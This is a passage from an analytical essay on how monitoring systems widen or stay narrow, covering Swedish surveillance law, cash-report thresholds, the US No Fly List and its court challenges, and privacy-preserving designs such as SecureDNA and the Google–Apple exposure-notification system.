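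Sweden also weakened safeguards it had promised. In 2008 it gave its signals intelligence agency access to internet cables and, after public protest, barred the police from directing the searches. In 2013 it let the police direct searches, on condition that they received nothing about matters already under criminal investigation. In 2019 legislators dropped this condition as impractical and instead prohibited the police from using the information in such investigations. Verfassungsblog calls these changes "safeguard rollbacks". The stated purpose of the surveillance stays much the same, and the changes are often too technical to attract much public attention. European courts have been the main check on them in Sweden.

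Failures are a more respectable reason for widening a system. Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol, the Christchurch attack led to a broader list of terrorist videos, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting led to looser rules on when OpenAI calls the police. A visible failure makes it much harder to oppose a wider system, even though it does not show that the wider system would have prevented the failure.

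Thresholds can fall in small steps that few people think worth resisting. Sweden at first required particular reasons to assume that a person would commit a serious crime. From 2015 a significant risk was enough, and the test was lower still for members of a dangerous organisation. The American threshold for cash reports stayed at $10,000 but fell in real terms because of inflation.

Volokh also describes a pressure that comes from enforcement. Some people who would prefer not to have a rule would still rather see it strictly enforced than watch others ignore it. Structuring may be an example. Customers had been splitting their deposits to avoid cash reports, and Congress made the practice a crime in 1986.

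One-sided penalties, like those that lead banks to file defensive reports, can widen a system without any new decision by legislators.

### Growth that people chose and growth that nobody decided on

The Additional Protocol is the best example of monitoring that widened by agreement, since governments negotiated it openly and each could decide whether to sign. The companies behind the terrorist-content list also announced their changes and gave reasons, but no legislature voted on the changes. OpenAI acted alone when it set its new criteria for calling the police.

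Inflation extended cash reporting to payments worth about an eighth of the original threshold, without any vote to do so. Singapore's detectives could get contact-tracing data under an older police power, though ministers had not intended this. FBI staff used filters to look for information about Americans before officials had decided whether that counted as searching.

This second kind of growth is harder to oppose, because there is no proposal to vote against. But legislators can prevent it more easily, by tying a threshold to inflation, stating that general police powers do not apply, or requiring a log entry whenever an official opens a message. None of these measures would have stopped the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security from deliberately opening tax records to immigration officers, and a court had to intervene.

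Governments have also cut back some monitoring. Singapore deleted its contact-tracing records, Congress let Section 215 lapse, and the Treasury exempted nearly 32 million companies from reporting their owners. Judge and Kashyap's description of a largely one-way ratchet fits bank reports better than monitoring in general.

### The No Fly List

The US No Fly List shows what can happen when a flag list is secret and the penalties for error are one-sided. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares every airline passenger's name, date of birth and sex with a list of people who may not board, but the check reveals little about passengers who do not match. The weakness is in how names are added to the list and removed from it.

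| Date | People on the list, approximately |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | 16 |
| October 2008 | 2,500 |
| December 2009 | 3,400 |
| February 2012 | 21,000 |
| August 2013 | 47,000 |
| June 2016 | 81,000, of whom fewer than 1,000 were Americans |

These figures come from officials, leaks and members of Congress, so they may not all have been counted the same way. A 2019 copy that a hacker found on an airline's unprotected server had more than 1.5 million entries, but many were aliases or alternative spellings.

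The No Fly List grew most steeply after Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 with a bomb in his underwear. His father had warned American diplomats about him, and his name was in a larger intelligence database, but he was not on the list. The government afterward lowered the standard for listing people. The Associated Press reported in 2012 that a person no longer had to be a threat to aviation to be listed.

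The criteria for the no-fly list now cover anyone considered a threat to commit terrorism against an aircraft, within the United States, or against American government facilities abroad, and anyone "operationally capable" of violent terrorism elsewhere. Officials need only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than police need for an arrest. They also have reason to add a name when unsure, because they can expect an inquiry if they leave off a bomber and will probably never hear about an innocent traveller they listed.

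Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, was an innocent traveller of this kind. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, and police detained her at San Francisco airport the following January. The agent learned of his mistake when lawyers questioned him in 2013. In 2014 a federal judge ordered the government to correct its records.

Later that year, in *Latif v. Holder*, a judge in Oregon ruled for 13 Americans and permanent residents who could not find out whether they were on the list or why. She held that the complaints procedure violated their right to due process. The government told seven of them that they were not on the list, and in 2015 it introduced a new procedure, which a federal appeals court found adequate for the remaining plaintiffs in 2019. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed Muslim men to seek damages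 from individual FBI agents. The men said the agents had kept them on the list because they refused to become informants.

*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned a similar claim. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that agents had offered to help get him off the No Fly List if he informed on members of his mosque in Portland. The government removed him in 2016, while his lawsuit was under way. It later declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had, and argued that this ended the case. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the declaration did not rule out listing him again for doing the same things in future. The justices did not decide whether the original listing was lawful, but they made it harder for the government to avoid a ruling by removing someone from the list.

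An American or permanent resident who is refused boarding can now apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which will say whether they are on the list. They can ask for the reasons and may receive an unclassified summary, or sometimes no reasons at all. They can reply in writing, and the head of the TSA makes the final decision. An appeals court can review that decision, partly on evidence kept secret from the traveller. Foreigners, who make up nearly all of the list, are not told whether they are on it. The courts have improved the treatment of some listed people without limiting how many the government may add.

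### Whether better design can keep a system narrow

Garfinkel, Drexler and Nielsen all think that better design can give people more security for each loss of privacy. Nielsen is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know, and he wonders why there has not been a much worse slide. Many privacy campaigners would dispute that observation. The tax records give Nielsen some support, since the limit Congress set in 1976 had stood for almost half a century when immigration officials obtained the addresses.

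Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* points to arms control, where the United States and Russia agreed to let surveillance aircraft fly over each other's military sites with limits on the cameras. Those limits kept the monitoring narrow, but they didn't stop the United States from leaving the treaty that governed the flights in 2020, or Russia from following in 2021.

The ten cases support the designers' claim that monitoring can limit what it discloses. SecureDNA screened real DNA orders without reading them, and the Google–Apple system alerted people without revealing to a government whom they had met. There is less evidence that monitoring stays narrow over time, because so many of the best designs have not been put into practice.

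Abelson and colleagues made the opposing case about phone scanning, arguing that once the scanner exists, only policy determines what it looks for. TraceTogether and the tax addresses fit this prediction, since neither technology prevented the new use. But policy can keep monitoring narrow, as it did for German tolls, and some designs, like the Google–Apple system, leave much less to policy. The argument is strongest for systems like Apple's scanner, where a new target requires only a new entry on a list.

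Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, distrusts the people in charge more than the technology. In response to Bostrom's panopticon, he argued that a government has to stay in power before it can prevent anything, so one that could watch everybody would use the system against its opponents. A state may also not want to solve a problem that it can solve. Many governments, for example, subsidise farming that damages the environment because a small group benefits.

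The FBI's searches for protesters and political donors support Tabarrok's argument, as do Nixon's attempts to use tax returns. Monitoring materials instead of people reduces the temptation but does not remove it. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Tabarrok did accept that modest international policing of dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could do some good.

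His argument is weaker against narrow systems in countries where someone other than the operator can object. Judges restricted the use of tax addresses, and browser makers punished Symantec. He was arguing against a single world government with total surveillance, which would have no outsider to object.

### Too easy to accept, or too narrow to work

Some critics of privacy technology worry that it will make wide coverage politically acceptable. Suppose the plain cameras in Volokh's example blur every face until a judge orders otherwise, and this wins over half of the 20 per cent of voters who opposed all cameras. If 30 per cent of these converts object to the cost, support for installing the cameras rises from 56 to 63 per cent. The blurring has helped to get the cameras installed, but 60 per cent of voters can still choose afterwards to remove it and add face recognition.

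This objection is strongest when the technology allows monitoring of something that nobody monitored before. Apple's careful cryptography, for example, was its main argument for putting a scanner on people's phones. The objection matters much less for DNA orders, because suppliers have to read them anyway and private screening means that fewer outsiders see them.

The opposite objection is that a narrow monitor misses whatever nobody thought to list, as the inspectors in Iraq did. Hash matching cannot recognise a new abuse image, and DNA screening may miss a redesigned protein. This is the main argument for broad access of the kind given to METR and Redwood at OpenAI.

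The two objections are connected, because a system that misses a disaster will probably not stay narrow for long. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler proposes allowing access to broader information when there is substantial evidence of a serious threat, much as a subpoena does. That works only if the narrow check turns up a first clue, and the routine audits in Iraq did not.
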